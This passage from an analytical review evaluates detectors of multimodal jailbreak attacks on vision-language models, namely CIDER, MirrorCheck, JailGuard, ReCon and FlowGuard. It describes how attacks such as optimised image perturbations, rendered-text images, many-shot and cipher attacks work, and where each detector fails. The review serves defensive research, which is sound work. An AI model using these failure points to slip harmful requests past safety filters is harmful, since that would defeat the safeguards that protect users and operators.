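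The detection rates look consistent across different queries, but they come from very few distinct images, and changing the queries is a mild test if the images stay the same. With 160 queries, 800 pairs would mean five images per query, but the reported results suggest fewer. A rate of 79.69% can't come from 800 pairs, since 637 flagged pairs would give 79.63% and 638 would give 79.75%. It does match 510 out of 640, and the three small success rates in the same row also fit 640 pairs (59, 15 and 7 successes) but not 800. So the main result probably comes from 160 queries and four images. The RedTeam-2K results do fit 800 pairs, which with 200 queries also means four images.

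This greatly affects how far the 79.69% figure can be trusted. If the 640 pairs were independent trials, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. If instead the verdict depended only on the image, and CIDER caught three images out of four, a 95% confidence interval for the share of new images it would catch would run from 19% to 99%. The actual uncertainty lies between these extremes, because the query also affects the score. For example, CIDER could have caught three of the images every time and the fourth only about one time in five, which would also produce a rate near 80%. Separate detection rates for each image would show whether this happened.

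The images may also be similar to one another. Qi and colleagues made their constrained images from the panda photograph and their unconstrained ones from random noise, so a test set built from their images could consist largely of that one photograph with several strengths of noise. A convincing test would use hundreds of different photographs, each optimised separately.

In the RedTeam-2K test, CIDER missed 149 of the 800 pairs. Of those, 15 (about 10%) still produced a harmful answer on LLaVA-1.5, and 125 (about 84%) did on MiniGPT-4. Without a detector, only 44% of all the pairs had succeeded on MiniGPT-4, so the attacks CIDER missed were much more likely to succeed on that model than the average attack. Perhaps the image that was hardest to detect also happened to work well against MiniGPT-4 and badly against LLaVA. With so few images, such a coincidence could determine the whole result.

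This makes the fall to 0% on LLaVA-1.5 look like a lucky case. In the ImgJP test, CIDER missed only 49 pairs, far fewer than in either of the other tests, and 28 of those attacks succeeded on LLaVA.

A later experiment gives a more typical result. Yeon and colleagues ran the attack of Qi and colleagues on LLaVA-1.5 with three other sets of requests, and used CIDER as one of their baselines. The attack success rate fell from 51.0% to 11.2% on the first set, from 53.2% to 12.0% on the second and from 50.5% to 13.6% on the third. Between 22% and 27% of the successful attacks therefore still worked. A detection rate of 80% would leave slightly fewer, 20%, if the missed attacks were as likely to succeed as the rest. This is the best independent support for CIDER on the kind of attack it was designed for. It suggests that the detection rate is about right, and that a firm should expect CIDER to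 greatly reduce successful attacks but not eliminate them.

### Does one threshold work for every model?

Xu and colleagues present it as a strength that a single threshold protects several models. They attribute this to the models' similar language-model backbones and to consistent noise patterns that attacks leave across models. This explanation seems unnecessary, because CIDER computes its score with LLaVA's encoder whichever model it guards, so the same input always gets the same score. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the official code in front of both LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen-VL-Chat and got identical results to three decimal places. The average AUROC was 0.655, on rendered-text and generated images that CIDER was not built to catch.

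CIDER might miss an image that an attacker optimised against a model whose image encoder is quite different from LLaVA's. The perturbation might move the image towards text in that model's embedding space but not in LLaVA's. Testing this would require a new set of altered images for each target model. Xu and colleagues report one CIDER detection rate for all five models, so they seem to have used the same images for all of them. Their success rates show that blocking those images helps each model, but not whether CIDER can detect images made for each model.

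### Running time and simpler filters

Xu and colleagues report that CIDER adds 1.02 seconds of processing per input. This raises the time for an answer from 6.39 to 7.41 seconds with LLaVA-1.5, and from 37.00 to 38.02 seconds with MiniGPT-4. This delay doesn't grow with the length of the answer, because CIDER finishes before the model starts generating its answer.

Yeon and colleagues measured 8.5 seconds per input for CIDER, more than eight times as long. They ran all the detectors on the same hardware, left out the time the model itself needs to answer, and say they used each method's recommended configuration. CIDER was the slowest detector in their comparison, and FlowGuard took about 1.3 seconds.

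Differences in hardware, image size or the way each team carried out the denoising could explain part of the gap between 1.02 and 8.5 seconds. If CIDER ran a diffusion network 350 times in a row, each pass would take less than 3 milliseconds at the faster timing, which is very fast for such a network, and a more ordinary 24 milliseconds at the slower one. The faster version may instead reach each of the seven checkpoints in a single pass, although this is only a guess from the timings. The difference matters to a firm because users may not notice an extra second on a six-second answer, but an extra 8.5 seconds would more than double the wait, including for harmless users.

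A much simpler filter may do nearly as well. Xu and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with non-local means, a classical method that averages each pixel with others that have similar surroundings. The attack success rates in the HarmBench test were as follows.

| Model | Diffusion denoiser | Non-local means |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.00% | 8.12% |
| InstructBLIP | 2.34% | 2.56% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 9.22% | 9.06% |
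| Qwen-VL | 1.09% | 0.78% |

The choice of denoiser made almost no difference on three of the four models. It mattered more on LLaVA-1.5, but even there the simple filter, non-local means, left the attack success rate far below the original 60%. Xu and colleagues prefer the diffusion model because it also keeps more of the picture's real detail. The protected models averaged 18.5 on a test of ordinary image tasks with the diffusion model, compared with 17.2 with non-local means.

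The comparison supports the general idea behind CIDER, since it shows that the signal doesn't depend on one particular denoiser. Almost any method that smooths fine noise seems to reveal it. The comparison also weakens the case for using a diffusion model, especially if denoising really takes closer to 8.5 seconds than to one. The released code offers a third option, a small neural network called DnCNN that cleans each image in one pass. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used DnCNN in their own version because the code doesn't include the diffusion model's weights. Anyone reproducing the main results therefore has to find suitable diffusion weights elsewhere, and should then set the threshold again.

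## Comparing an input with a regenerated or altered copy: MirrorCheck and JailGuard

Unlike CIDER, which compares two versions of an image without running the protected model, MirrorCheck and JailGuard need the model's output. MirrorCheck generates a picture from the model's description of the image and compares it with the original, so it can catch only attacks that make the description inaccurate. JailGuard makes several slightly altered copies of the input and compares the model's answers to them, so it works best on a model that refuses when the alterations stop the attack from working.

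### How MirrorCheck works

The basic version has four steps.

1. The protected model turns the image into text, usually a caption.
2. A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, draws a new picture from that text.
3. One or more image encoders compute embeddings of both pictures, and the detector averages the cosine similarities.
4. If the average is below a threshold τ, the detector flags the input.

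If an attacker alters a photo of a dog so that the model captions it "a red bus in a city street", the generator draws a bus, whose embedding is far from that of the dog photo. If the caption were correct, the generator would draw a dog, perhaps of a different breed and in a different garden. Fares and colleagues compare embeddings because a pixel-by-pixel comparison would treat those differences as a mismatch.

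MirrorCheck's results also support the decision not to compare the image directly with the caption. A baseline that used CLIP to compare each image with the model's text classified only 51% to 62% of images correctly, where guessing would give 50%. That is surprisingly poor, given that OpenAI trained CLIP to match images with captions, so a better-tuned version might narrow the gap.

The detector uses several encoders because an attacker may have optimised the image against one of them. In tests on UniDiffuser, a model that can both caption and generate images, one version of CLIP rated attacked images as more similar to their regenerated copies than clean images were to theirs (0.807 against 0.750 on average). With that encoder alone, the detector caught 37% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 64% of the clean images. The attacker had probably used the same encoder to make, for example, a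 dog's embedding resemble a bus's, so the image matched the bus that the generator drew from the caption. Averaging five versions of CLIP, including this one, raised the detection rate to 87% and cut the false positive rate to 13%.

Detection accuracy can also depend on the image generator. For one attack on Img2Prompt, a system that answers questions about images by first describing them, accuracy with a single encoder was 84% using Stable Diffusion and 96.5% using ControlNet. But the average gap between clean and attacked images was almost identical with both generators, so part of the difference in accuracy may come from the samples. The choice of generator probably matters more for images that generators draw badly, such as charts and screenshots, than for the ordinary photographs that made up most of these tests.

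Fares and colleagues set the threshold τ where the detection rate exceeds the false positive rate by the largest margin, which requires examples of the attack. The false positive rate for the same model and encoder changes from one attack to the next, so they also seem to have set τ separately for each attack. A firm wouldn't know which attack is coming and would need one threshold for all of them. The rule also doesn't limit the false positive rate. With five encoders, the detector flagged roughly 9% to 22% of clean images.

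### Wrong captions are not jailbreaks

Fares and colleagues tested MirrorCheck on seven multimodal models, with 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images per experiment. The tasks were captioning, describing images and answering questions about them. In the AttackVLM attacks, the attacker picks an unrelated caption and alters the image until the model produces similar text. Attack-Bard moves the image's embedding away from its original position, and Attack-MMFM makes the correct text less likely. Further tests used standard attacks on two image classifiers. All of these attacks are designed to produce a wrong description or label, and none is a jailbreak.

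The table shows each detector's accuracy, the share of all images it classified correctly, on some of the tests. The MirrorCheck column is for a randomised version described below.

| Model | Attack | MirrorCheck | CIDER | JailGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | AttackVLM, by querying the model | 98% | 80% | 83% |
| BLIP-2 | AttackVLM, by querying the model | 99% | 77% | 80% |
| BLIP-2 | Attack-Bard | 95% | 87% | 89% |
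| LLaVA | Attack-MMFM | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| OpenFlamingo | Attack-MMFM | 81% | 84% | 87% |
| MiniGPT-4 | AttackVLM, by transfer from another model | 67% | 85% | 85% |

MirrorCheck performs very well on the captioning models, but it no longer outperforms the other methods on LLaVA, OpenFlamingo and MiniGPT-4. Jailbreak researchers at the time mostly used LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. The weak result on MiniGPT-4 comes largely from the clean images, whose average similarity to their regenerated copies was only 0.65, compared with 0.76 for UniDiffuser. MiniGPT-4's descriptions of clean images probably give the image generator less information.

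How well these results carry over to jailbreaks depends on whether the altered image also makes the model's caption wrong. The attack of Qi and colleagues might do this, if the model answered a caption request with a hateful sentence instead of describing the panda. An attacker who optimises the image together with harmful queries has less reason to change the caption. The model could then describe a panda correctly and MirrorCheck would pass the image, but it could still lead the model to answer a harmful query. The accuracies in the table are therefore not estimates of how many jailbreaks MirrorCheck would catch.

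The same problem affects the evidence on adaptive attackers. The randomised version picks its generator and encoders at random for each input and adds a little noise to the encoders' weights, so that an attacker can't optimise against a fixed target. Fares and colleagues attacked it with full knowledge of the system. Accuracy was about 95% with three encoders at the two lower noise levels and above 98% with seven, although the test used only ten pairs of images and target captions. In a second attack, the attacker knew the detector's encoders. Accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, with one encoder and was 85% with five.

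Fares and colleagues attribute this resistance to a conflict between the attacker's aims. The caption has to be wrong, but an image generated from it has to match the original. A jailbreak attacker doesn't face this conflict, because the caption can stay correct.

MirrorCheck is also slow. Fares and colleagues measured about 15 seconds per image: 0.2 for the caption, 5 for the new picture and 10 for the comparison. They report that cutting the image generator from 50 steps to 10 reduces the total to 1.2 seconds. That figure equals 0.2 seconds for the caption plus 1 second for the picture, so it seems to leave out the comparison, which would bring the total to about 11 seconds.

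### How JailGuard works

*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is based on the idea that attacks are fragile. A perturbation depends on precise pixel values, so a slight blur may disable it, while an ordinary question about a photo should get much the same answer either way. JailGuard makes eight altered copies of an input, runs the protected model on each and checks whether the answers agree. For images, it picks at random among blurring, rotating and reducing the number of colours.

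To compare the answers, JailGuard turns each into an embedding and computes the cosine similarity S of every pair. It then divides each answer's row of similarities by the row's sum, so that the row looks like a probability distribution Q, and measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between every two rows:

$$Q_i(k)=\frac{S_{ik}}{\sum_m S_{im}},\qquad D_{ij}=\sum_k Q_i(k)\log\frac{Q_i(k)}{Q_j(k)}$$

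JailGuard flags the input if any divergence D reaches the threshold, which is 0.025 for images. Suppose there are three copies. The answers to the first two have a similarity of 0.9, and the third answer, a refusal, has a similarity of 0.5 to each of them. Dividing each row by its sum turns the first row (1, 0.9, 0.5) into (0.417, 0.375, 0.208) and the third row (0.5, 0.5, 1) into (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). The divergence of the first row from the second is 0.004, but from the third it is 0.18, so the single refusal is enough to flag the input.

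JailGuard also flags any input for which all eight answers contain a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". Without this rule, it could miss an attack that the alterations disable in all eight copies, because the model may refuse every time and the answers would then agree.

JailGuard checks whether answers are consistent across copies of one input. It doesn't measure whether the image and the text belong together, so a cat photo with a tax question should pass as long as the eight answers about tax are similar. False alarms can occur when altering the input changes the correct answer. For example, if a user asks which way an arrow in a picture points, rotating the picture changes the answer.

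Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested the image version on MiniGPT-4 with 600 harmless inputs and 400 attacks, half of them perturbations and half rendered text. They had confirmed that every attack worked on that model. JailGuard detected 88.25% of the attacks. Its overall accuracy of 82.90% implies that it also flagged 124 of the harmless inputs, a false positive rate of about 21%. These results probably overstate its performance somewhat, because the researchers chose the threshold and the mix of alterations using 70% of the same data.

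### Why JailGuard depends on refusals

Xu and colleagues compared JailGuard with CIDER on perturbation attacks against five models. The times are for one input and an answer of up to 300 tokens.

| Model | JailGuard's detection rate | Time without a detector | Time with JailGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 32.25% | 5.46 s | 47.83 s |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.50% | 6.39 s | 53.21 s |
| MiniGPT-4 | 69.50% | 37.00 s | 313.78 s |
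| Qwen-VL | 77.50% | 6.02 s | 48.48 s |
| GPT-4V | 94.00% | 7.55 s | 61.04 s |

Xu and colleagues attribute the spread to the models' own safety training. When blurring disables a perturbation, the input becomes a plain harmful request with a harmless picture. JailGuard then detects the attack if the model refuses such requests, because the eight responses either disagree or are all refusals. If the model answers them anyway, its eight harmful answers are similar and JailGuard misses the attack. LLaVA-1.5 is a clear example of such a model, since Weng and colleagues found that it gave harmful answers about as often with a blank image as with most optimised images. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues accept this limit and exclude models without safety training from their scope.

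InstructBLIP doesn't quite fit the explanation. Xu and colleagues call it poorly aligned when they discuss its low detection rate, but list it among the models with strong safety alignment when they discuss attack success, because it rarely gave harmful answers. Both descriptions could be partly right, since InstructBLIP often gives neither a harmful answer nor a refusal, for example when it repeats the words in the picture. If it does something similar here, the answers agree and contain no refusal phrase, so JailGuard misses the attack. JailGuard needs explicit refusals, which a low attack success rate doesn't guarantee.

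The 94% for GPT-4V is also less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4V already resisted most of these attacks. It would probably have refused many of the inputs that JailGuard flagged. JailGuard is thus least effective on the models that most need protection. Some of the low rates may also reflect poor tuning, since Zhang, Zhang and colleagues warn that the settings are specific to each model and recommend adjusting them before use.

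JailGuard doesn't depend on refusals to detect attacks that cause wrong captions, because disabling the perturbation changes the caption whether or not the model ever refuses. This may be why its accuracy in the MirrorCheck experiments stayed between 79% and 89% on every model.

A firm could try to avoid the problem by running the eight copies through a different model with better safety training. In a small test on text attacks, replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o improved detection by 2% to 13%. But a perturbation made for one model may not affect another. The second model would then refuse the harmful request all eight times, which gives no more information than one refusal and takes eight times the computation.

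The other obstacle is the extra computation. In tests by Xu and colleagues, JailGuard multiplied the time per input by 8.05 to 8.76, and on MiniGPT-4 a user would have waited more than five minutes. Running the copies in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that four copies worked nearly as well as eight on text inputs, so it may be possible to halve the computation.

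### ReCon and other second views

In their 2026 comparison of defenses, Zhang, Wang and colleagues name ReCon as the most relevant detector that reconstructs a second view of the input, and say they couldn't test it because there was no public code. Their description doesn't match the method in *ReCon* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which reconstructs a list of scores, not the image or the text.

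ReCon starts with a list of unsafe concepts, such as "illegal gambling", written by a language model. CLIP measures how close the user's image and text each are to every concept, which gives two scores per concept. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to restore it, is trained only on scores from harmless inputs, so it restores unusual patterns of scores badly. ReCon treats the input as a likely jailbreak when ‖z − ẑ‖² reaches a threshold, where z is the list of original scores and ẑ is the restored list. This is closer to learning what ordinary inputs look like than to comparing an input with a copy.

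When ReCon flags an input, it cleans the image with a diffusion model instead of blocking the request, and finds the three unsafe concepts closest to the input. It replaces each concept with a harmless counterpart, such as "Gambling Regulatory Compliance" for illegal gambling, and adds an instruction before the user's text to answer from a safe perspective on those topics. On MM-SafetyBench, a set of rendered-text and generated-image attacks, this cut the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.6 from 47.94% to 1.78%. On the strongest perturbations of Qi and colleagues, the rate on LLaVA-1.5 fell from 67.33% to 10.59%.

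Most of this protection comes from the added instruction. Without the detector, the instruction reduced LLaVA-1.6's rate of harmful answers to 2.41%. The detector is meant to leave harmless inputs alone, and it seems to do that fairly well. LLaVA-1.6's score on general image tasks fell only from 46.2 to 45.4, and harmless inputs took about 0.02 seconds longer to process. He and colleagues found role-play attacks harder to handle because a long story hides the unsafe concept. On a set that includes such attacks, LLaVA-1.5 still gave harmful answers 10.61% of the time, down from 56.36%.

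Zhang, Wang and colleagues came closer to a true second view with a system that has the protected model transcribe any text in the image and describe the rest in a sentence, then gives the result to a text filter. The system doesn't compare the transcript with the image, so it needs neither a generator nor a refusal from the protected model. On rendered-text attacks, filters that had blocked none of the images blocked 67% to 90% of them after transcription. Transcription also led the filters to block more harmless but risky-sounding requests in images, raising the share blocked by 9 percentage points with LlamaGuard-3 and by 69 with WildGuard.

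## Comparing text-only, image-only and joint predictions: FlowGuard

FlowGuard needs only predictions of the first token, whereas JailGuard needs eight finished answers. Yeon and colleagues presented FlowGuard at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. In their tests, it greatly reduced the success of perturbation, rendered-text and split attacks. It is less clear that consistency checking explains this reduction, because the most useful of FlowGuard's four measurements is of the model's certainty, not of whether image and text agree.

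### Three runs for one token

As before, the three predictions are P_t from the text alone, P_v from the image with a neutral prompt, and P_tv from both together. FlowGuard reduces them to four numbers, scores how unusual those are, and blocks the input if the score is above a threshold.

The first token often indicates whether the model will refuse, because refusals tend to begin with words such as "I" or "Sorry" and compliant answers with words such as "Sure". Comparing more of the answer helps little. When Yeon and colleagues went from one token to ten, AUROC rose from 0.942 to 0.948, while the time per input rose from 1.3 to 12.8 seconds. Checking three tokens caught 2.1% of the attacks missed when checking only one. Yeon and colleagues suggest using the longer check only for borderline scores, which seems sensible because it would mainly help against attackers who learn to delay the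 harmful part of the answer.

### The four measurements

If token i has probability p_i, the entropy of a prediction is

$$H(P)=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

This is 0 bits when the model is sure of the next token and 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from an approximation Q is

$$D_{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is 0 if the two are identical and has no upper limit, and swapping P and Q generally changes it. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and runs from 0 to 1 bit. It is the entropy of the average of the two predictions, minus the average of their entropies:

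$$JSD(P\|Q)=H\!\left(\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\right)-\tfrac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2}$$

Yeon and colleagues name each of FlowGuard's four numbers. Visual uniqueness is the joint prediction's divergence from the text-only prediction, and text uniqueness is the joint prediction's divergence from the image-only one. Redundancy is the agreement term, 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and synergy is the fall in entropy when the model has both inputs.

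Suppose the vocabulary contains only "I", "Sure" and "The", and an attacker pairs a harmful request with an altered photograph. From the text alone the model would probably begin a refusal, so P_t = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). A description of the image would probably begin with "The", so P_v = (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). With both inputs P_tv = (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), and the likeliest token is now "Sure", which neither input favoured by itself. Visual uniqueness is

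$$0.3\log_2\frac{0.3}{0.8}+0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.1}+0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.1}\approx 0.94$$

and the same calculation with P_v gives a text uniqueness of 1.24. The average of P_t and P_v is (0.45, 0.1, 0.45), which has an entropy of 1.369. Each of the two has an entropy of 0.922, so their Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.447 and redundancy is about 0.55. The joint prediction has an entropy of 1.485, so synergy is 0.922 − 1.485, or about −0.56. The model has become less certain with more information.

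For comparison, a harmless input might be a photo of a cat with the question "What is this?" For the tokens "A", "The" and "It", P_t might be (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), P_v might be (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and P_tv might be (0.9, 0.05, 0.05).

| Measurement | Altered photo, harmful request | Cat photo, "What is this?" |
|---|---|---|
| Visual uniqueness | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Text uniqueness | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| Redundancy | 0.55 | 0.88 |
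| Synergy | −0.56 | 0.68 |

Visual uniqueness barely differs between the two cases, because the image changes the answer in both, as it should in the second. The other three numbers differ clearly.

None of the four numbers depends on what the tokens mean. If every "Sure" became "Sorry" in all three predictions, the numbers would stay the same. FlowGuard therefore can't directly distinguish a harmful opening from a harmless one, and can only use differences in how the three predictions are shaped and how they overlap.

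### Names from information theory

The names of the four numbers come from partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer (2010) introduced in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*. It divides the information that two sources provide about an outcome into redundancy (what both provide), a uniqueness term for each source (what only that source provides) and synergy (what they provide only in combination). Suppose two people each toss a coin, and a lamp lights only if the results differ. One toss alone gives no information about the lamp, but the two together determine whether it lights, so all the information is synergy.

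FlowGuard is inspired by this decomposition but uses substitutes that are available from a single input. Yeon and colleagues explain that computing the decomposition exactly would require the full joint distribution of high-dimensional variables, which is intractable for a modern model.

The substitutes don't quite match their names. If Y is the answer, X_v the image and X_t the text, the decomposition satisfies

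$$I(X_v,X_t;Y)=R+U_v+U_t+S,\qquad I(X_t;Y)=R+U_t$$

where I is the information that the sources provide about Y. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves U_v + S, which is what the image adds for someone who already has the text. Averaged over many inputs, FlowGuard's visual uniqueness would estimate this sum and not U_v alone. By the same reasoning, FlowGuard's synergy would average out to S + (U_v + U_t)/2. (Both results assume that the model's text-only and image-only predictions behave like true conditional probabilities, which is only roughly right.) A high "synergy" could therefore mean just that the image and the text each contributed something separate. And for a single input it can be negative, as in the example, whereas no part of the real decomposition ever is.

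A detector can still use these numbers, since they only have to separate attacks from harmless inputs. But the theory gives FlowGuard little support, and a study that did estimate the real decomposition found mixed evidence for its premise. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, analysed 26 open models on four sets of multiple-choice questions about images. Like FlowGuard, they compared text-only, image-only and joint predictions, but they replaced the missing input with noise and estimated each quantity over a whole dataset.

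Redundancy was consistently small. This fits poorly with the idea that image and text normally lead to compatible predictions, which Yeon and colleagues summarise for general readers by saying that the three views "tend to align". It doesn't refute that idea, because multiple-choice answers differ from the first token of a free answer, and redundancy in the strict sense differs from similarity between two predictions. But it suggests that agreement poorly describes how a model answers an ordinary question about a picture, since usually neither the question nor the picture alone settles the answer.

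Synergy does better, since on two of the four datasets, models with more synergy were also more accurate (a rank correlation of about 0.75) and lost more accuracy when Xiu and colleagues removed the image. But the level of synergy varied greatly between models. On MMBench, a general test of visual reasoning, it was 1.11 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.17 for Gemma3-4B. What counts as an ordinary combination of image and text therefore depends on the model, which is a good reason to fit a separate detector to each one, as Yeon and colleagues do.

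### How the detector learns what is ordinary

FlowGuard trains on 10,000 pairs from VQAv2, a large collection of everyday photographs with short questions about them. It computes the four numbers for each pair and fits an isolation forest to them, without using any attack examples.

An isolation forest is a set of random decision trees, here 100 of them. Each tree repeatedly picks one of the four numbers and a random cut-off, and splits the data there, until a given point is alone. A point in a dense cluster takes many cuts to isolate, while one far from the rest takes only a few. The anomaly score is

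$$s(x)=2^{-E[h(x)]/c(n)}$$

where E[h(x)] is the average number of cuts needed to isolate x and c(n) is the number to expect for a random tree built on n points. If ten cuts are typical and an input needs ten, it scores 0.5. If it needs five, it scores 2^(−0.5), or about 0.71. FlowGuard blocks anything above 0.5.

Yeon and colleagues give a good reason not to train on known attacks. When they trained a small neural network to recognise attacks from the same four numbers, it reached an AUROC of 0.982 on MM-SafetyBench, the source of its training examples, but only 0.612 on VLSafe and 0.558 on VLSU. The isolation forest scored 0.915, 0.878 and 0.885 on the same three datasets, respectively.

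The choice of an isolation forest seems to matter more than FlowGuard's explanation suggests. FlowGuard describes harmless inputs as a compact cluster with attacks scattered around it. Other standard outlier detectors ought to do well on data like that, yet a one-class support vector machine scored 0.545 on VLSU and an autoencoder 0.605. Perhaps the cluster has an awkward shape, or those detectors needed more tuning. The paper also doesn't specify whether they used the same four numbers. Given these results, it would be unwise to swap in another detector without new tests.

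FlowGuard needs little data. AUROC was 0.865 with 100 harmless pairs and 0.935 with 1,000, and it levelled off at 0.942 with about 2,000. At 1.3 seconds each, 2,000 pairs take about 45 minutes, so a firm could repeat the process on its own traffic or whenever it changes models.

### Results

The main tests used nine attacks, each with requests from MM-SafetyBench, VLSafe and VLSU. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the three sets. Yeon and colleagues built the 70B model themselves by connecting Llama-3.1-70B to a CLIP image encoder and training only the projector.

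| Attack | Method | LLaVA-1.5 alone | LLaVA-1.5 with FlowGuard | 70B model with FlowGuard | GPT-4.1-mini with FlowGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain harmful request | 38.2% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 4.1% |
| Many-shot | 64 invented dialogues before the request | 56.7% | 13.6% | 12.2% | 15.5% |
| ArtPrompt | Forbidden words drawn with keyboard characters | 51.9% | 9.1% | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| PAIR | Another model rewrites the request up to 20 times | 52.6% | 11.2% | 9.9% | 12.9% |
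| FigStep | Request typed in the image | 83.6% | 7.3% | 6.1% | 7.8% |
| VAJM | Perturbation attack of Qi and colleagues | 51.6% | 6.4% | 5.0% | 7.1% |
| APGD | Second perturbation attack | 56.7% | 6.7% | 5.3% | 7.4% |
| Universal Master Key | Optimised image and optimised text ending | 95.0% | 8.5% | 8.1% | 10.7% |
| Colour cipher | Colours in the image stand for forbidden words | 93.6% | 8.9% | 8.4% | 11.3% |
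| Jailbreak in Pieces | Image optimised to resemble harmful content, with a generic prompt | 86.9% | 8.7% | 7.5% | 9.8% |

On LLaVA-1.5, the highest rate for any attack and request set was 14.2%, for the many-shot attack with MM-SafetyBench requests. The abstract by Yeon and colleagues summarises the results as a fall from above 90% to below 15%, but those figures come from different attacks. The attacks that started above 90% ended near 9%, while the one that ended near 14% started below 60%.

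FlowGuard is weakest against the three attacks that work through the text. About 21% of those that would have succeeded on LLaVA-1.5 still did, compared with roughly 10% of the attacks that involve the image. This may follow from how visual uniqueness and synergy are defined. If the text determines the answer and the picture is irrelevant, the joint prediction is nearly the same as the text-only one. Visual uniqueness is then close to 0, and synergy shrinks to half the difference in entropy between the image-only and text-only predictions, which doesn't measure how the model combined image and text. Yeon and colleagues recommend pairing FlowGuard with a defense designed for text, which most firms would need anyway because so many jailbreaks use text alone.

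Yeon and colleagues report an overall AUROC of 0.942 on LLaVA-1.5. The AUROCs for individual attacks range from 0.901 for many-shot to 0.974 for plain harmful requests, and average 0.939.

The last two columns of the table don't show how much the detector reduces attack success, because the undefended success rates for those models are missing. OpenAI trained GPT-4.1-mini to refuse harmful requests, and it may have refused many of these without the detector. Three of the attacks, VAJM, APGD and Universal Master Key, also need the model's gradients, which OpenAI doesn't provide. The images for these attacks were presumably made using another model, and such images are often much less effective on a new target. The 7.1% success rate for VAJM could mean that the detector works well or that the attack rarely worked even without it.

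On the two other open models with full results, FlowGuard kept the success rate of every attack to at most 14.5% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) and 13.8% (Gemma-3-4B). Oddly, the undefended rates are almost the same on all three open models. Plain MM-SafetyBench requests succeeded 38.2% of the time on LLaVA-1.5, 39.5% on Qwen and 37.5% on Gemma, and VAJM succeeded 51.0%, 52.1% and 50.2% of the time. These models come from different developers and differ in training and age, and other researchers have found gaps of tens of percentage points between models on the same harmful inputs. This similarity is hard to explain, so the extra models add less confidence than they normally would.

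An independent test would help, but Jing and colleagues left FlowGuard out of the comparisons in their SelfGuard paper of November 2026.

### Disagreement or uncertainty?

Yeon and colleagues tested each measurement alone to find out which ones matter. Synergy had an AUROC above 0.88 on all three attack sets. Redundancy, the most direct measure of agreement between image and text, had an AUROC of about 0.32 on VLSU. A score that far below 0.5 is informative, but in the opposite direction from the theory, because it means the text-only and image-only predictions usually agreed more for these split attacks than for harmless inputs.

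The neutral prompt may be one reason. A model describing a picture often begins with "The" or "This", whatever the picture shows. Answers to VQAv2 questions more often begin with words like "Yes", "Two" or "Red", so the two predictions should disagree for ordinary questions. A longer answer to an open-ended request is more likely to share its first word with a description. If so, redundancy partly measures what kind of question the user asked. Yeon and colleagues found that rewording the neutral prompt in four ways barely changed the four numbers on 1,000 images, and they conclude that the image-only prediction depends mainly on what the image shows. But the same result would follow if nearly every description began with the same word.

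Synergy does not measure whether the predictions agree, because it depends only on how uncertain each prediction is and not on which tokens the model favours. In the worked example, changing the image-only prediction from (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) makes it identical to the text-only prediction. This raises redundancy from 0.55 to 1, but synergy stays at −0.56.

The full detector does little better on attacks than synergy does alone. Its AUROC in the comparison of outlier methods was 0.915, 0.878 and 0.885 on the three attack sets, and the second figure is slightly below the 0.88 that synergy reportedly exceeds alone. The separate figures for each attack on that set are all above 0.90, so the two sets of results probably used different harmless inputs. The other three measurements can still detect some attacks without synergy. Leaving synergy out lowered the score by 0.125 on VLSafe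 and 0.110 on VLSU, which would put the other three at roughly 0.75 and 0.78. Visual uniqueness was most useful on VizWiz, a set of harmless photographs taken by blind people, where leaving it out lowered the score by 0.150. The other three measurements may do more to keep odd but harmless inputs from looking suspicious than to catch attacks.

FlowGuard is more than an uncertainty detector, however. Yeon and colleagues also built a detector that used only the entropy of the prediction, and it left an average attack success rate of 58.7%, compared with 8.3% for FlowGuard and about 67% with no defense. The useful signal is apparently the change in uncertainty when the model gets both inputs, and measuring that change requires the separate text-only and image-only runs. FlowGuard therefore compares modalities, but it checks "consistency" only in a loose sense.

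Yeon and colleagues think that attacks change the model's certainty by disrupting how it combines image and text. The results for plain harmful requests suggest another explanation. These requests contain no jailbreak technique, yet FlowGuard separates them from harmless inputs better than it does any of the nine attacks. A model close to the boundary between refusing and complying would spread its probability over "I", "Sorry" and "Sure", which would lower synergy even if nobody had tampered with the image. LLaVA-1.5 is probably close to that boundary quite often, since it gave harmful answers to 38% of the plain requests.

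Hesitation can't explain all of FlowGuard's results. Yeon and colleagues say a simpler confidence-based detector fails because attacks such as FigStep and VAJM often make the model highly confident in a compliant answer. A confident joint prediction gives negative synergy only if the separate predictions are, on average, even more confident. In their illustration of a rendered-text attack, the text-only prediction is vague while the image-only and joint predictions are sharp, which makes synergy positive. The cat photo with "What is this?" shows the same pattern, yet FlowGuard stops most FigStep attacks, so something else must separate them from harmless inputs. The difference could come from the effect of the harmful words on the first token, or from the format, since FigStep's instruction to act on text in an image is unlike a typical VQAv2 question.

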